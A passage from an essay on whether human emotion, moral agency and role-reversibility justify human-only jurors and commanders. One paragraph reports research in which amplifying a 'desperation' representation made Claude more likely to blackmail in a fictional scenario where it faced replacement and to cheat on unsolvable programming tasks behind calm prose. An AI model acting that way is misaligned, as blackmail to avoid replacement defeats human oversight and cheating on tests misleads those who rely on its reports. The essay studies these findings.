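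All of these enemies were lawful targets, and Walzer did not claim that the laws of war protect a soldier who is bathing or smoking. He thought the refusals to shoot revealed that the enemy is a person whose life matters, which the laws do not emphasize. The emotion therefore did more than enforce the rules. It is harder to say whether it did good, because the Austrian whom Lussu spared may have gone home to his family or may have directed artillery at Lussu's men the next morning.

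The stories also depend on the soldier seeing one man doing something ordinary. A commander deciding about the ammunition store may see only a map reference and an estimate that four people will die. If restraint depends on seeing the person, those with the most power to kill will often lack it. Commanders can still imagine the four people, and drone video might help, but the stories are evidence only of how riflemen react.

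A few memorable cases also do not show how common such restraint is. The American combat historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed after the Second World War that no more than about a quarter of riflemen fired at the enemy in a typical battle. Later historians found little sign that he had collected the data, though many writers have treated his claim as proof of a natural reluctance to kill. Fear, confusion and the lack of a visible target could also explain why men did not shoot.

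### When emotion distorts

In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, the economists Eren and Mocan (2018) measured how a bad mood affects judges' sentences in Louisiana, where people take college football very seriously. They studied 9,234 first-time juvenile offenders whom 209 judges sentenced between 1996 and 2012, and used betting odds to identify the games that Louisiana State University (LSU) was expected to win. In the week after LSU unexpectedly lost, sentences were about 32 days longer, a 6% increase on an average of 514 days. The increase had disappeared by the second week, and unexpected wins had no significant effect.

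After an LSU football loss, sentences were about 72 days longer from judges with an undergraduate degree from LSU and 11 days longer from other judges, which makes it more likely that the judges' own feelings were responsible. Black defendants received about 43 extra days and white defendants about five. In a comparison that left football out, the two groups received similar sentences for similar offences, so a loss may have brought out a bias that was otherwise too small to detect.

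These estimates are imprecise. There were only 14 unexpected losses, and the margin of error around the 32 days runs from roughly 6 to 58. The difference between black and white defendants is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Losing also did not affect whether judges put a juvenile in custody or on probation. But even the low end of the range, about an extra week under a court's supervision, is too much for anyone to serve because of a football score.

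Psychologists would call the judges' anger *incidental*, because it had nothing to do with the case, whereas dread of convicting an innocent man is *integral* to it. Someone who thinks jurors need emotion can consistently welcome integral emotions and condemn the influence of incidental ones. But people often cannot tell which kind they are feeling. A judge who is still angry on Monday about Saturday's game may find a burglar's excuses unusually irritating and believe that the burglar is the reason.

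Emotions that do concern the case can also rest on a mistake. When Scott Sundby interviewed jurors from Californian death penalty trials, most of those who had chosen death mentioned the defendant's lack of remorse. Jurors judge this largely by watching a defendant who often says nothing. The legal scholar Susan Bandes reviewed the research in *Remorse and Criminal Justice* (2016) and found no good evidence that people can recognise remorse from someone's face or posture. A frightened teenager may look sullen, and some psychiatric drugs make a defendant look indifferent. People are not much better at recognising lies. In a large review of experiments, Bond and DePaulo (2006) found that people correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. These findings count against the courts' belief that jurors need to see a witness, and against convicting Henry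 Justus, the defendant in the UNC mock trial, because of his "menacing" stare.

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, found a much larger bias in Florida. When the jury pool was all white, juries convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white ones. When the pool included at least one black person, the gap disappeared. Critics of human juries can fairly cite this, but it is not clearly evidence against emotion. The white jurors may have held false beliefs about black defendants, or found it easier to imagine a white defendant's innocence. Changing the mix of people was also enough to remove the gap, with no need for jurors to be less emotional.

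### Anger in Iraq

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks emotion does the most damage in war. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he relied heavily on a 2006 US Army mental health survey of about 1,300 soldiers and 450 marines in Iraq. Around 10% said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels.

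Arkin concluded that a robot could follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, though he did not expect it to be perfect. It would not act out of revenge for a dead friend. It would also have no need to protect itself, so it could wait to see whether an approaching man was armed, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first.

The survey doesn't support a conclusion this strong. It relied on what soldiers were willing to report, and those who had seen heavy fighting had more reason to be angry and more opportunities to mistreat someone. It also measured beatings and property damage more than decisions about targets, and a robot that never abused a prisoner might still mistake a villager for a fighter.

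Arkin's robot would also lack whatever stopped Orwell and Lussu from shooting. Human Rights Watch made this point in *Losing Humanity* (2012). It added that a dictator could order emotionless robots to fire on a crowd when his own troops might refuse. Arkin seems to have seen part of the problem, because his design included a substitute for a soldier's guilt. This component, which he also called "guilt", would restrict the robot's use of weapons if it caused more harm than expected.

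Wilson concedes that emotion can lead to revenge killings and cruelty, but she replies that AI systems are no more predictable than people, because nobody can fully explain what the systems do. That may be a good reason to distrust AI systems, but it does not reduce the danger that angry soldiers pose to civilians.

### Raw and trained emotion

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that even the kinder feelings are bad guides. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compared empathy, meaning feeling what someone else feels, to a spotlight, because it draws our attention to one person, usually someone attractive, nearby or similar to ourselves, and away from everyone else. He described an experiment in which Daniel Batson and colleagues told people about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was on a waiting list for treatment. Most of those asked to imagine how she felt chose to move her up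 the list, ahead of children with a stronger claim, while most of those asked to stay objective did not.

Jurors who empathize with Jones's fear as Smith punches him may want to convict somebody, while jurors who empathize with Smith's terror of prison may want to let him go. Neither feeling bears on who took the suitcase. Empathy is also a poor guide to how many people a decision puts at risk. A commander who has met one frightened family in the village may protect them by choosing a target that endangers ten unseen families.

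Bloom recommended compassion, by which he meant caring about someone's welfare without sharing their pain, and he thought people need some such motive to do good at all. This puts him closer to emotion's defenders than his title suggests. He and they could both accept that jurors should care what happens to Smith and Jones but should not decide the case by how vividly they can imagine being either of them.

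The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed a version of this in *Poetic Justice* (1995). She borrowed Adam Smith's idea of a spectator who feels for everyone involved, has no personal stake, and checks each feeling against the facts. This spectator would immediately discard anger about a football game, but would keep anger at a cruel assault unless the defendant turned out to be the wrong man. Defenders of emotion can then argue that good jurors and commanders have trained emotions, unlike the raw ones of the judges in Louisiana and the angriest soldiers in Iraq.

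This reply is reasonable, but it becomes circular if an emotion counts as trained whenever it leads to a good decision. The reply holds only if some training actually works. The Louisiana judges had legal degrees and, at an average age of 56, plenty of experience, yet LSU's losses still affected their sentences. They had probably never been told about the effect, though, and a judge who knew of it could postpone a hearing or check her sentence against earlier ones. Jurors get almost no training and have to rely on the judge's instructions and on one another.

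In 2011, Warner and colleagues described a US Army programme in Iraq in which officers used film clips to discuss battlefield ethics with their soldiers. Afterwards, soldiers reported less mistreatment of civilians and were more willing to report a comrade for it. The study had no comparison group, and the soldiers may just have learned which answers their officers wanted. If the programme did work, it may have done so by making the rules clearer rather than by changing what soldiers felt.

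That possibility weakens the claim that human deciders need emotion to restrain them. Reluctance to kill holds some people back, but so do clear rules, discipline and the fear of a court martial, and anger works against restraint. Restraint therefore depends on which emotions a soldier has and who commands him. The claim about noticing holds up better if it is restated as a claim about how much weight people give to what they notice. Damasio's patients knew the rules and were intelligent enough to apply them, yet they treated a failed poisoning as a minor matter, and nothing else they had made up for the missing reaction. This is evidence about how human brains arrive at the right weights, and it leaves open whether something without feelings could arrive at them another way.

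## Whether AI systems have feelings or act for moral reasons

The second premise of the argument for human-only roles is that AI systems lack the capacity the role requires. If that capacity is emotion, whether the premise is true depends on which part of emotion the role needs. Suppose a commander dreads killing the villagers near the ammunition store. The dread feels unpleasant. It also keeps his mind on the villagers and makes him look for another plan, and his staff may hear it in his voice. An AI system could have a functional emotion, an internal state that affects its behaviour as dread affects the commander's, without feeling anything. It could also produce worried-sounding sentences without any such state. Damasio's patients seem to have lost both the feelings and their effects, so studying them cannot show which of the two a good juror needs.

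### Compassionate replies

AI systems are already good at displaying emotion. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people compare written replies to someone's account of a personal experience. The participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate than human ones, including replies from trained crisis-line responders. They did so even when they knew which replies the AI had written.

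People may react differently to replies about their own troubles than to replies about a stranger's. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, studied more than 6,000 people who received replies about their own emotional situations. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers labelled some as human. Participants rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The label mattered most when the reply emphasised sharing the person's feelings or caring about them. Ratings also fell when participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

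The two results are compatible, since an AI label can make people value a reply less even when it is better written than most human ones. People seem to want both the right words and someone who means them. A judge who tells a victim that the court recognises her suffering is supposed to be sincere, and the victim might find the statement moving until she learned that a language model had written it. But Rubin's participants wanted comfort, whereas a defendant may care more about whether the judge is right than about whether she feels sorry for him.

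### Emotion concepts inside a language model

A language model processes text as lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers look for patterns in those numbers that correspond to concepts. Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, studied how models infer what a person in a text is feeling. Psychologists think people's emotions depend on how they appraise a situation, such as whom they hold responsible for it. When the researchers altered the models' internal representations of these appraisals, the emotions that the models attributed to people changed roughly as this theory predicts. A model reading a trial transcript may therefore infer a person's emotions partly from how that person appraises events, and not only from associations between words such as "punched" and "afraid".

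That study was about recognising other people's emotions. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published research on whether emotion concepts also influence a model's own conduct. According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of this research, Anthropic found 171 representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. These representations tracked the emotional tone of the conversation, and manipulating them changed what the model did. In Anthropic's account, strengthening desperation made the model more likely to use blackmail in a fictional scenario where it faced replacement, and to cheat on programming tasks it could not solve honestly. It sometimes cheated while writing calm, methodical prose, so its tone did not reliably show which state was influencing its behaviour.

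Anthropic concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", but did not claim that Claude feels them. The critique compares this conclusion with what emotions do in biological systems, to identify what else Claude's states would have to do to serve the same functions. Persistence may be one of the main differences. Anthropic reported that Claude's representations of emotions mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the current text, so the representation of fear is active while the model writes a passage about a frightened character. A juror's dread can last for days, but nobody seems to have tested whether a model's representations persist like that during a long trial.

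So we can no longer safely assume that AI systems lack functional emotions altogether. But having them does not necessarily make a system a better juror or commander, since desperation made Claude behave worse, just as anger about football made judges harsher. An AI juror's equivalent of unease would be useful only if it made the model more careful with weak evidence.

### Whether anything is felt

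Experiments like these cannot show that a model feels anything, because an internal state could have the same effects without the model experiencing anything. A model's statements about itself are also weak evidence, because it has learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of feelings and could probably produce similar ones whether or not it had feelings.

Researchers disagree about what to look for instead. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, recommend checking whether a system has the features that are important according to each scientific theory of consciousness. According to one theory, information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of a system at once, which could in principle happen in a computer. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which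 case having the right architecture would not be enough. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, leans toward a similar view, noting that a faster heartbeat is part of being excited. As long as experts disagree about which theory is right, nobody can establish whether a language model feels dread. Nobody therefore knows enough to exclude AI systems from juries on the grounds that they certainly feel nothing, but a court would also have no good grounds for telling a defendant that its AI juror cared about him.

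### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could never remove. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they offered two. The first concerns rules:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules.
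2. Nobody can do that, because any set of rules will sometimes give an answer that a sensible person can see is wrong.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgment.

Distinguished defenders of the second premise include the philosopher John McDowell, who thought that any moral code, however carefully drawn up, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. The first premise is less plausible than it once was, because nobody wrote down rules for when a language model should call a use of force unreasonable. The model learned from examples, as people partly do. One could describe the trained network as a huge set of rules, but perhaps one could describe a brain that way too.

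Their other argument does not depend on machines making worse decisions:

1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must have beliefs and desires, or be able to hold a consideration in mind and treat it as counting in favour of the act.
3. Machines can do neither.
4. So there is a moral objection to letting machines decide whom to kill, even if they choose exactly the targets a good soldier would choose.

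Purves and his colleagues defended the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but he obeys the rules and kills only lawful targets. The other is a sociopath who also obeys the rules but is unmoved by any moral reason for them. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war. Purves and his colleagues conceded that armies inevitably recruit a few sociopaths, but they thought a policy of recruiting them in large numbers would be much worse, and they compared deploying autonomous weapons to such a policy.

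A natural objection is that people are often judged by what they do. A surgeon who operates only for the money has not wronged the patient she cures. The unease about the racist soldier may also come from a reasonable worry that he might stop following the rules when they no longer let him kill the people he hates. This worry is hard to set aside, even when he is assumed never to break a rule. If he really never would, the villagers he spares have no obvious complaint about his motives, though his comrades may still despise him.

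Courts do sometimes examine a juror's reasons for a verdict. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), a juror had argued for conviction because the defendant was Mexican, and the US Supreme Court held that the usual secrecy of deliberations must give way to such evidence. The objection to machines, however, is that they have no reasons at all, rather than bad ones like that juror's. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) uses this difference to argue, against Purves and his colleagues, that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to real soldiers, who are likely but not certain to act for the right ones. That argument may not hold for systems that learn from human text, because a language model can pick up a prejudice without hating anyone, as the experiments on African American English suggest.

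The third premise depends on what beliefs and desires are. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that neither has to be conscious. Someone who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this does not feel like anything. On that view, a system acts for a moral reason if it represents helping a stranger as right, wants to do what is right, and helps the stranger because of both. Researchers can partly test whether a current model fits this description. If a model's output cites the villagers as the reason it advised against a strike, researchers can remove the villagers from the scenario and see whether the advice changes. If it doesn't, the villagers were not the reason. Passing many such tests would not satisfy someone who thinks that having a reason requires experience.

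Even if the argument succeeds, it does not lead to a ban. Purves and his colleagues accepted that fewer mistakes could outweigh their objection. Suppose human crews wrongly attack civilians in ten of every hundred strikes and machines do so in four. To rule out the machines, the objection would have to justify six more wrongful attacks per hundred strikes, which would be hard to explain to the victims' families. Purves and Jenkins later returned to the question with Skerker in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, where they acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters so much whether a person or a machine does the killing.

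Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, argues that soldiers never have a moral duty to kill in war. At most they have permission, so somebody still has to decide whether to use it, and compassion or mercy can lead a person not to. She adapts this from the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who valued the human ability to hold fire at a lawful target, as Walzer's soldiers did. If killing were sometimes a strict duty, as when a gunman is about to shoot a hostage, mercy towards the gunman would be a mistake. The weak point in her argument is the claim that such duties never arise in war. A commander who could save a besieged village only by attacking the besiegers seems to have a duty to attack. Even where killing is only permitted, officers could program a weapon to hold fire whenever the military gain was small, which would spare many of the same people. Misselhorn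 could reply that the officers had shown the mercy and the weapon had only carried it out.

### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent, and argues that it could not:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer for what it does.
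2. To act for a moral reason, one must value something, so that the reason matters to one.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz gives the example of someone who asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but it has never been in pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to the person's reason. Similarly, a robot that carries someone's heavy shopping is just following an instruction, since it doesn't know what aching arms feel like. She expects machines to pursue substitutes for what matters. A programmer who wants a robot to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccination, but the robot would go wrong again in the next unforeseen situation.

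These examples fit the software of 2021 better than today's. Véliz wrote that people can program an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. A current language model would have no difficulty with the vaccination case, and in the UNC mock trial, ChatGPT changed its position after reading the other models' responses. Bad arguments can also change a model's answer, so this is not yet evidence of sensitivity to *good* reasons. Véliz's third premise, that "entities that do not feel cannot value", does not depend on the technology. On that premise, a more capable machine that felt nothing would still have only a weighted list.

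Semler disputes that premise. We know that harming an octopus is wrong without knowing what its pain is like, and people who have never been refugees can understand why being one matters morally. Véliz can reply that all these people have felt *some* pain and can extrapolate from it. Semler doubts that extrapolation explains much of their understanding, since ordinary sadness may give someone little insight into another person's depression. An agent that had never felt anything could still know what pain does to people, that they want it to stop, and that causing it is wrong. Semler thinks this may be enough for the agent to know its obligations. She admits that her case is partly speculative, because no known being understands morality without being conscious.

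Organisations may come closest to being moral agents without feelings. A well-run benefits office feels nothing, yet it can learn that its letters distress widows, accept this as a reason to rewrite them, and apologise. Many philosophers think that such bodies can be moral agents. But as Semler points out, an organisation has conscious members. In this example, a clerk probably noticed that the widows were upset. The example therefore shows that a decision can respond to suffering even when the organisation as a whole feels nothing, but not that the office would have noticed the problem if nobody in it could feel.

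Véliz also worries that calling algorithms moral agents lets the people who build and use them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about the label, but it does not show that the label is false. Semler's conclusion is limited too. She says that opponents of robot judges cannot simply assert that robots are not moral agents, and must explain why sentencing requires a *conscious* moral agent. She leaves open that they might succeed.

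### A life behind the words

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another decade in worse health. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethics experts, does what it suggests, and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks most readers will find this shallow, although nobody would criticise Adam for using an app to calculate mortgage interest.

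Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow explains the difference as follows:

1. A moral decision belongs to a particular person, who cannot escape responsibility for it by following advice.
2. How much weight moral advice deserves depends partly on the adviser's life, and on whether he stands behind his words.
3. To stand behind one's words, one must have a life that guilt could blight, and a face and body in which others can recognise remorse.
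4. Machines have no such life or body.
5. So machines have no moral authority and cannot make moral decisions of their own.

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, argues that someone can read a message on a tea towel, think about it, and decide to live by it. She is replying to the point that the same sentence can be profound when a wise person says it and banal on a tea towel. She also changes the story so that Adam is paralysed by indecision, time is running out, and an AI called Hal can predict most of his choices. Asking Hal which option best fits his values and his father's no longer seems shallow, and Adam remains responsible. This is a good defence of using AI to support decisions, but a weaker defence of delegating decisions to it, because Hal is useful only in helping Adam decide as Adam would.

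Sparrow's first premise applies well to jurors. A juror who asked a chatbot whether Smith was guilty and voted accordingly would have failed to do her job, even if the chatbot was right. His second premise fits jurors badly, because courts pick them at random and learn little about their lives. An eighteen-year-old who has never faced a serious moral choice has the same vote as a retired nurse, and Smith, who has to accept the verdict, knows almost nothing about either. A jury's authority must therefore come mainly from something other than its members' wisdom. Commanders are different, because their soldiers often know what they have done before and may have more trust in an order from an officer who has had to live with the results of earlier ones.

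The third premise raises a problem about how we judge other people. Sparrow says that we normally see emotions in people's faces without inferring them, whereas no amount of machine output could remove doubt about what is going on inside the machine. But Bandes found that people are bad at recognising remorse in defendants, and a defendant with a rigid face would fail Sparrow's test through no fault of his own. Researchers can also now compare a model's output with its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted concepts in Claude models' internal activity and asked the models whether they detected anything. The best model correctly named the planted concept about 20% of the time. A model's reports about itself are therefore sometimes accurate but usually not, which supports Sparrow's distrust of them. The experiment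 also suggests that the doubt could shrink as methods improve.

Even a reliable report of remorse might describe only a functional state. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will need to respond appropriately to blame, since they are bound to make mistakes. A robot could do that by changing its behaviour. Gogoshin suggests that a machine might detect what matters morally and be moved by it without being capable of remorse. Sparrow would not count such responses as remorse, because nothing in the robot's life would have gone badly.

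### A juror who feels nothing

Suppose Ruth, a member of Smith's jury, has never felt compassion, guilt or dread. She knows that prison ruins lives and that being robbed is frightening, and she accepts both as reasons to be careful. She follows the evidence closely, gives intentions their proper weight, and changes her mind when another juror makes a better argument. Should the judge excuse her?

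The law would give the judge little reason to excuse Ruth. American federal law excludes people whose infirmity leaves them unable to "render satisfactory jury service", and by assumption Ruth's service is excellent. Excusing her would also require courts to examine jurors' inner lives. They would have to question people whose medication dulls their emotions, and would probably dismiss some who feel a great deal but show little of it. It therefore seems right to let her serve. If so, a real verdict does not require compassion or dread, which seriously weakens the constitutive argument from emotion.

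Someone who accepts that argument has a few ways to resist. Véliz could say that Ruth has at least felt physical pain, so she has some idea of what she may be inflicting on Smith. But one can then suppose that Ruth has never felt anything. Véliz would deny that this Ruth acts for moral reasons, but the trial would go as before, and neither Smith nor the other jurors could tell the difference. It is hard to say what Smith would have lost. One could also accept a single juror like Ruth but object to twelve, as Purves and his colleagues distinguished tolerating a few sociopaths from recruiting an army of them. With only one, the other eleven can still be troubled by the case. But if all twelve reason as well as she does, it is unclear what the others' unease added to the verdict.

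The most serious doubt is whether anyone like Ruth exists. Damasio's patients were intelligent and still misjudged attempted murder, so a judge who learned that a real juror felt nothing would have reason to worry about that juror's judgment. The same worry applies to an AI system. The example assumes that Ruth reasons well, but the developers of an AI juror would have to show that it does, and existing experiments do not show this. The state could also put Ruth herself on trial for robbery, which it could not do to a language model.

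## Whether a juror must be someone who could stand trial

Ruth, the imaginary juror who feels nothing, could one day be a defendant herself, and an AI juror could not. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that this difference is a reason to keep people on juries even if machines become better at reaching the right verdict. They accept that people can currently catch disastrous errors that machines miss, but they expect this defence of human judgment to "wear thin" as technology improves. Their own argument is meant to work even against a perfectly accurate machine:

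1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same judgment themselves, so that the two sides could have swapped places.
2. Nobody can put an AI system on trial or punish it.
3. So there is a reason not to let AI systems judge people, however accurate they are.

They call the condition in the first premise role-reversibility, and they illustrate it with a citizen on a jury and a king with absolute power. Both apply a law that sends anyone who takes property by force to prison, and on the same evidence both correctly find Smith guilty. Only the citizen has to live under the rule she is imposing, because nobody can try the king, and an AI judge is like the king in this respect.

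In a 2019 review for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale quotes the core of the argument, which is that a juror should be able to say that citizens have chosen to impose these limits on themselves, and that "it just so happens" that someone else must answer to those limits this time. The defendant should be able to say that citizens run the process themselves, and that someone else happens to be running it today.

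In Magna Carta, a man's peers were people of his own rank. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson interpret the "peers" in "jury of your peers" as people who could have been in the defendant's place. They argue that this idea explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep the jury, though they do not claim that juries began for this reason. On their view, jurors matter because they respond to the act of judging "as humans, not as officials", even if their sense of right and wrong is no better than that of judges.

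Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue partly from outcomes, since they think role-reversibility helps people take the process seriously. But they also say that it has intrinsic value even if it never makes a verdict more accurate, and this constitutive claim is more distinctive. Role-reversibility also differs from the argument from emotion. Pasquale thinks courts owe people a hearing from someone who can grasp viscerally what a prison stay involves. That standard would count against Ruth and perhaps against many jurors who have led sheltered lives. Role-reversibility only requires that the state could send the juror to prison, so it lets Ruth serve but excludes the machine.

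The two scholars conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. They offer this "for the sci-fi enthusiasts among us", but it is a serious test, which a machine would pass only if it could commit a crime and had something to lose by being convicted. If a company deleted a model that kept returning bad verdicts, that would be more like dismissing a juror than trying her under the law she applies. For people and machines to be fully able to swap the roles of juror and defendant, people would presumably also have to sit on the juries that tried machines.

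### Afrouzi's reply

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), the inventor of the syntax monster, criticizes this argument in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, although he also opposes AI judges. He argues that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. A democracy with human judges needs it to achieve those ends, but one with machine judges might achieve them in other ways, so role-reversibility would no longer be necessary. He concludes more generally that when a new technology arrives, people should examine a formal ideal separately from the substantive ideals that usually accompany it.

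Suppose, for example, that the point of subjecting judges to their own rules is to prevent self-serving rules. A king can punish poaching savagely because he owns the deer and will never stand trial for taking one. A machine has no property to protect, so it lacks that motive, although the company that built it may have motives of its own. Restrictions on who may build and audit the machine might then provide the protection that role-reversibility provides among people.

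Or suppose the point is self-government. Voters could approve an AI court in a referendum, knowing that any of them might end up before it. They would then have constrained themselves, as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want, but they would not be running the process. The two scholars could reply that people can also vote for a king, and that his judgments would still not be acts of self-government. That comparison is less convincing if voters can inspect the court and abolish it at the next election, since much of what is wrong with kings is that nobody can remove them. But even then, no citizen would have to decide what happens to Smith. The disagreement is over whether that is a loss in itself, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi's distinction between forms and ends does not settle it.

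### Jurors who will never be defendants

Many human jurors will never plausibly face the charge they are trying. In England, men sit on juries in infanticide cases, though only a mother who kills her baby while mentally disturbed after giving birth can commit that offence. A retired teacher may sit on the jury in a trial for rigging interest rates but is very unlikely ever to be charged with it. Judges, too, seldom stand trial on the charges they usually hear.

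The strength of this objection depends on what "could have been the defendant" means. If it means that the juror had a real chance of facing the charge, many human jurors fail the test, and courts should look for jurors who are at risk. American federal law does roughly the opposite, since it generally excludes people with felony convictions, who are more likely than most to face another charge. If it means only that the law applies to the juror, nearly every adult passes, but the condition may do little to make jurors take judging seriously. Anatole France joked that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges, and a banker on the jury may never have imagined needing to break that law.

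Role-reversibility also requires that the defendant could have been a juror, and existing courts often don't meet this requirement. Federal juries exclude non-citizens and anyone under 18, though prosecutors can charge both. Henry Justus, the 17-year-old in the UNC mock trial, could not have served on a jury.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can treat these cases as defects to repair, or say that the ideal applies to the jury as an institution rather than to each juror and defendant. Either reply seems fair. A society can value an ideal that its courts meet imperfectly, and an AI jury would not meet it at all. But if a democracy can tolerate so many exceptions, role-reversibility is probably one value among several rather than a minimum condition for a legitimate trial.

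### A defendant who prefers the machine

No court has such figures, but suppose that human juries convict 40 of every 1,000 innocent defendants and an AI jury would convict 10. An innocent defendant who knew this would have good reason to ask for the AI jury, and it might not console him to hear that human jurors could have been in his position.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson concede that accuracy may sometimes outweigh role-reversibility. Role-reversibility hardly seems worth the liberty of thirty innocent people, but it could easily be decisive if the difference were one person in a thousand, or too small to measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in bail, sentencing and parole, that the technology has also drawn attention to the limits of human judgment, so the comparison is likely to keep coming up.

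The idea behind role-reversibility also gives some support to AI jurors. If any citizen could be the next defendant, every citizen has a reason to want the court least likely to convict her by mistake.

One solution would be to let defendants choose whether to accept AI jurors. If role-reversibility is meant to protect the defendant, he should be able to give it up, but if it is part of how citizens govern themselves, he can't give it up on their behalf. American law gives some support to both views. In federal court, a defendant who wants a judge instead of a jury needs the prosecution and the court to agree, which suggests that juries are not only for his benefit. Yet a defendant also gives up his jury by pleading guilty.

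Letting defendants choose between a jury and a machine might also make the choice less free. If everyone knew that the machine was more accurate, innocent defendants would tend to choose it, while guilty ones would prefer the jury because it was more likely to make a mistake. Jurors might then suspect anyone who had chosen them, and an innocent defendant who wanted other people to judge him would face a higher risk of conviction.

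### Mercy

A juror who thinks "that could have been me" may be more willing to let someone off. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) also argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate". The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* describes how a human judge can ask whether she would have done the same in the defendant's circumstances, and how the answer may give her reasons that go beyond the letter of the law. According to the essay, a machine cannot put itself in the defendant's position, so he has little to appeal to.

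Even if that is true of current machines, it does not show that automating mercy is impossible in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave that February, offers a better clue. According to the summary, justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved, and legal rules cannot fully explain it. This suggests that a rule stating exactly who should receive mercy would make it part of justice instead, because anyone who met the rule's conditions could demand leniency as a right.

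The argument may show that nobody can write a complete rule for mercy, but a language model can recommend leniency without one. It is unclear whether Wu's simulated juror showed mercy to the woman who had concealed a murder weapon or just found her less to blame, but the same question arises about many human acquittals. Undeserved leniency is also not always mercy, since few people would call a lottery that released one prisoner in ten merciful. Mercy has to be a response to something about the person, and it is not obvious why a machine could never respond to the same thing.

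The claim would be more promising if it were about who is entitled to show mercy. Only the person who is owed money can forgive the debt. Similarly, if a crime is partly a wrong against the community, its members may be entitled to forgo some of the punishment, and jurors can do this on their behalf. An AI system is not a member of the community, so it has nothing to forgive. It could reduce a sentence for reasons that sound merciful, but the reduction would be mercy only if people had adopted it as their own. The 2026 lecture makes a milder claim than the 2023 essay, and one that is easier to defend, that the merciful part of judgment will be "far harder to automate".

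Mercy also does not require role-reversibility, though being open to the same judgment may make people more merciful. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez place their argument in a tradition that runs from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca. But Seneca addressed *On Mercy* to the emperor Nero, and one of his definitions of mercy is leniency by a superior towards an inferior when setting a punishment. Kings have pardoned many people whose place they could never have taken.

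### Mandatory death sentences

Mandatory sentences are perhaps the closest existing law comes to automated punishment, because the legislature fixes the penalty before anyone has heard about the defendant. In 1972, the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, partly because juries seemed to impose it arbitrarily. North Carolina responded by making death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder.

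In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a state law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson had waited in a car as a lookout while two other men robbed a convenience store and one of them shot the cashier dead. He had been drinking heavily, and he testified that one of the robbers had hit him and threatened to kill him if he did not come along. Once the jury convicted him, none of this could affect his sentence. The lead opinion said that whoever decides on a death sentence must be able to consider "compassionate or mitigating factors stemming from the diverse frailties of humankind". It added that American juries had often refused to convict when death was automatic, much as English juries had once undervalued stolen goods to spare thieves from execution.

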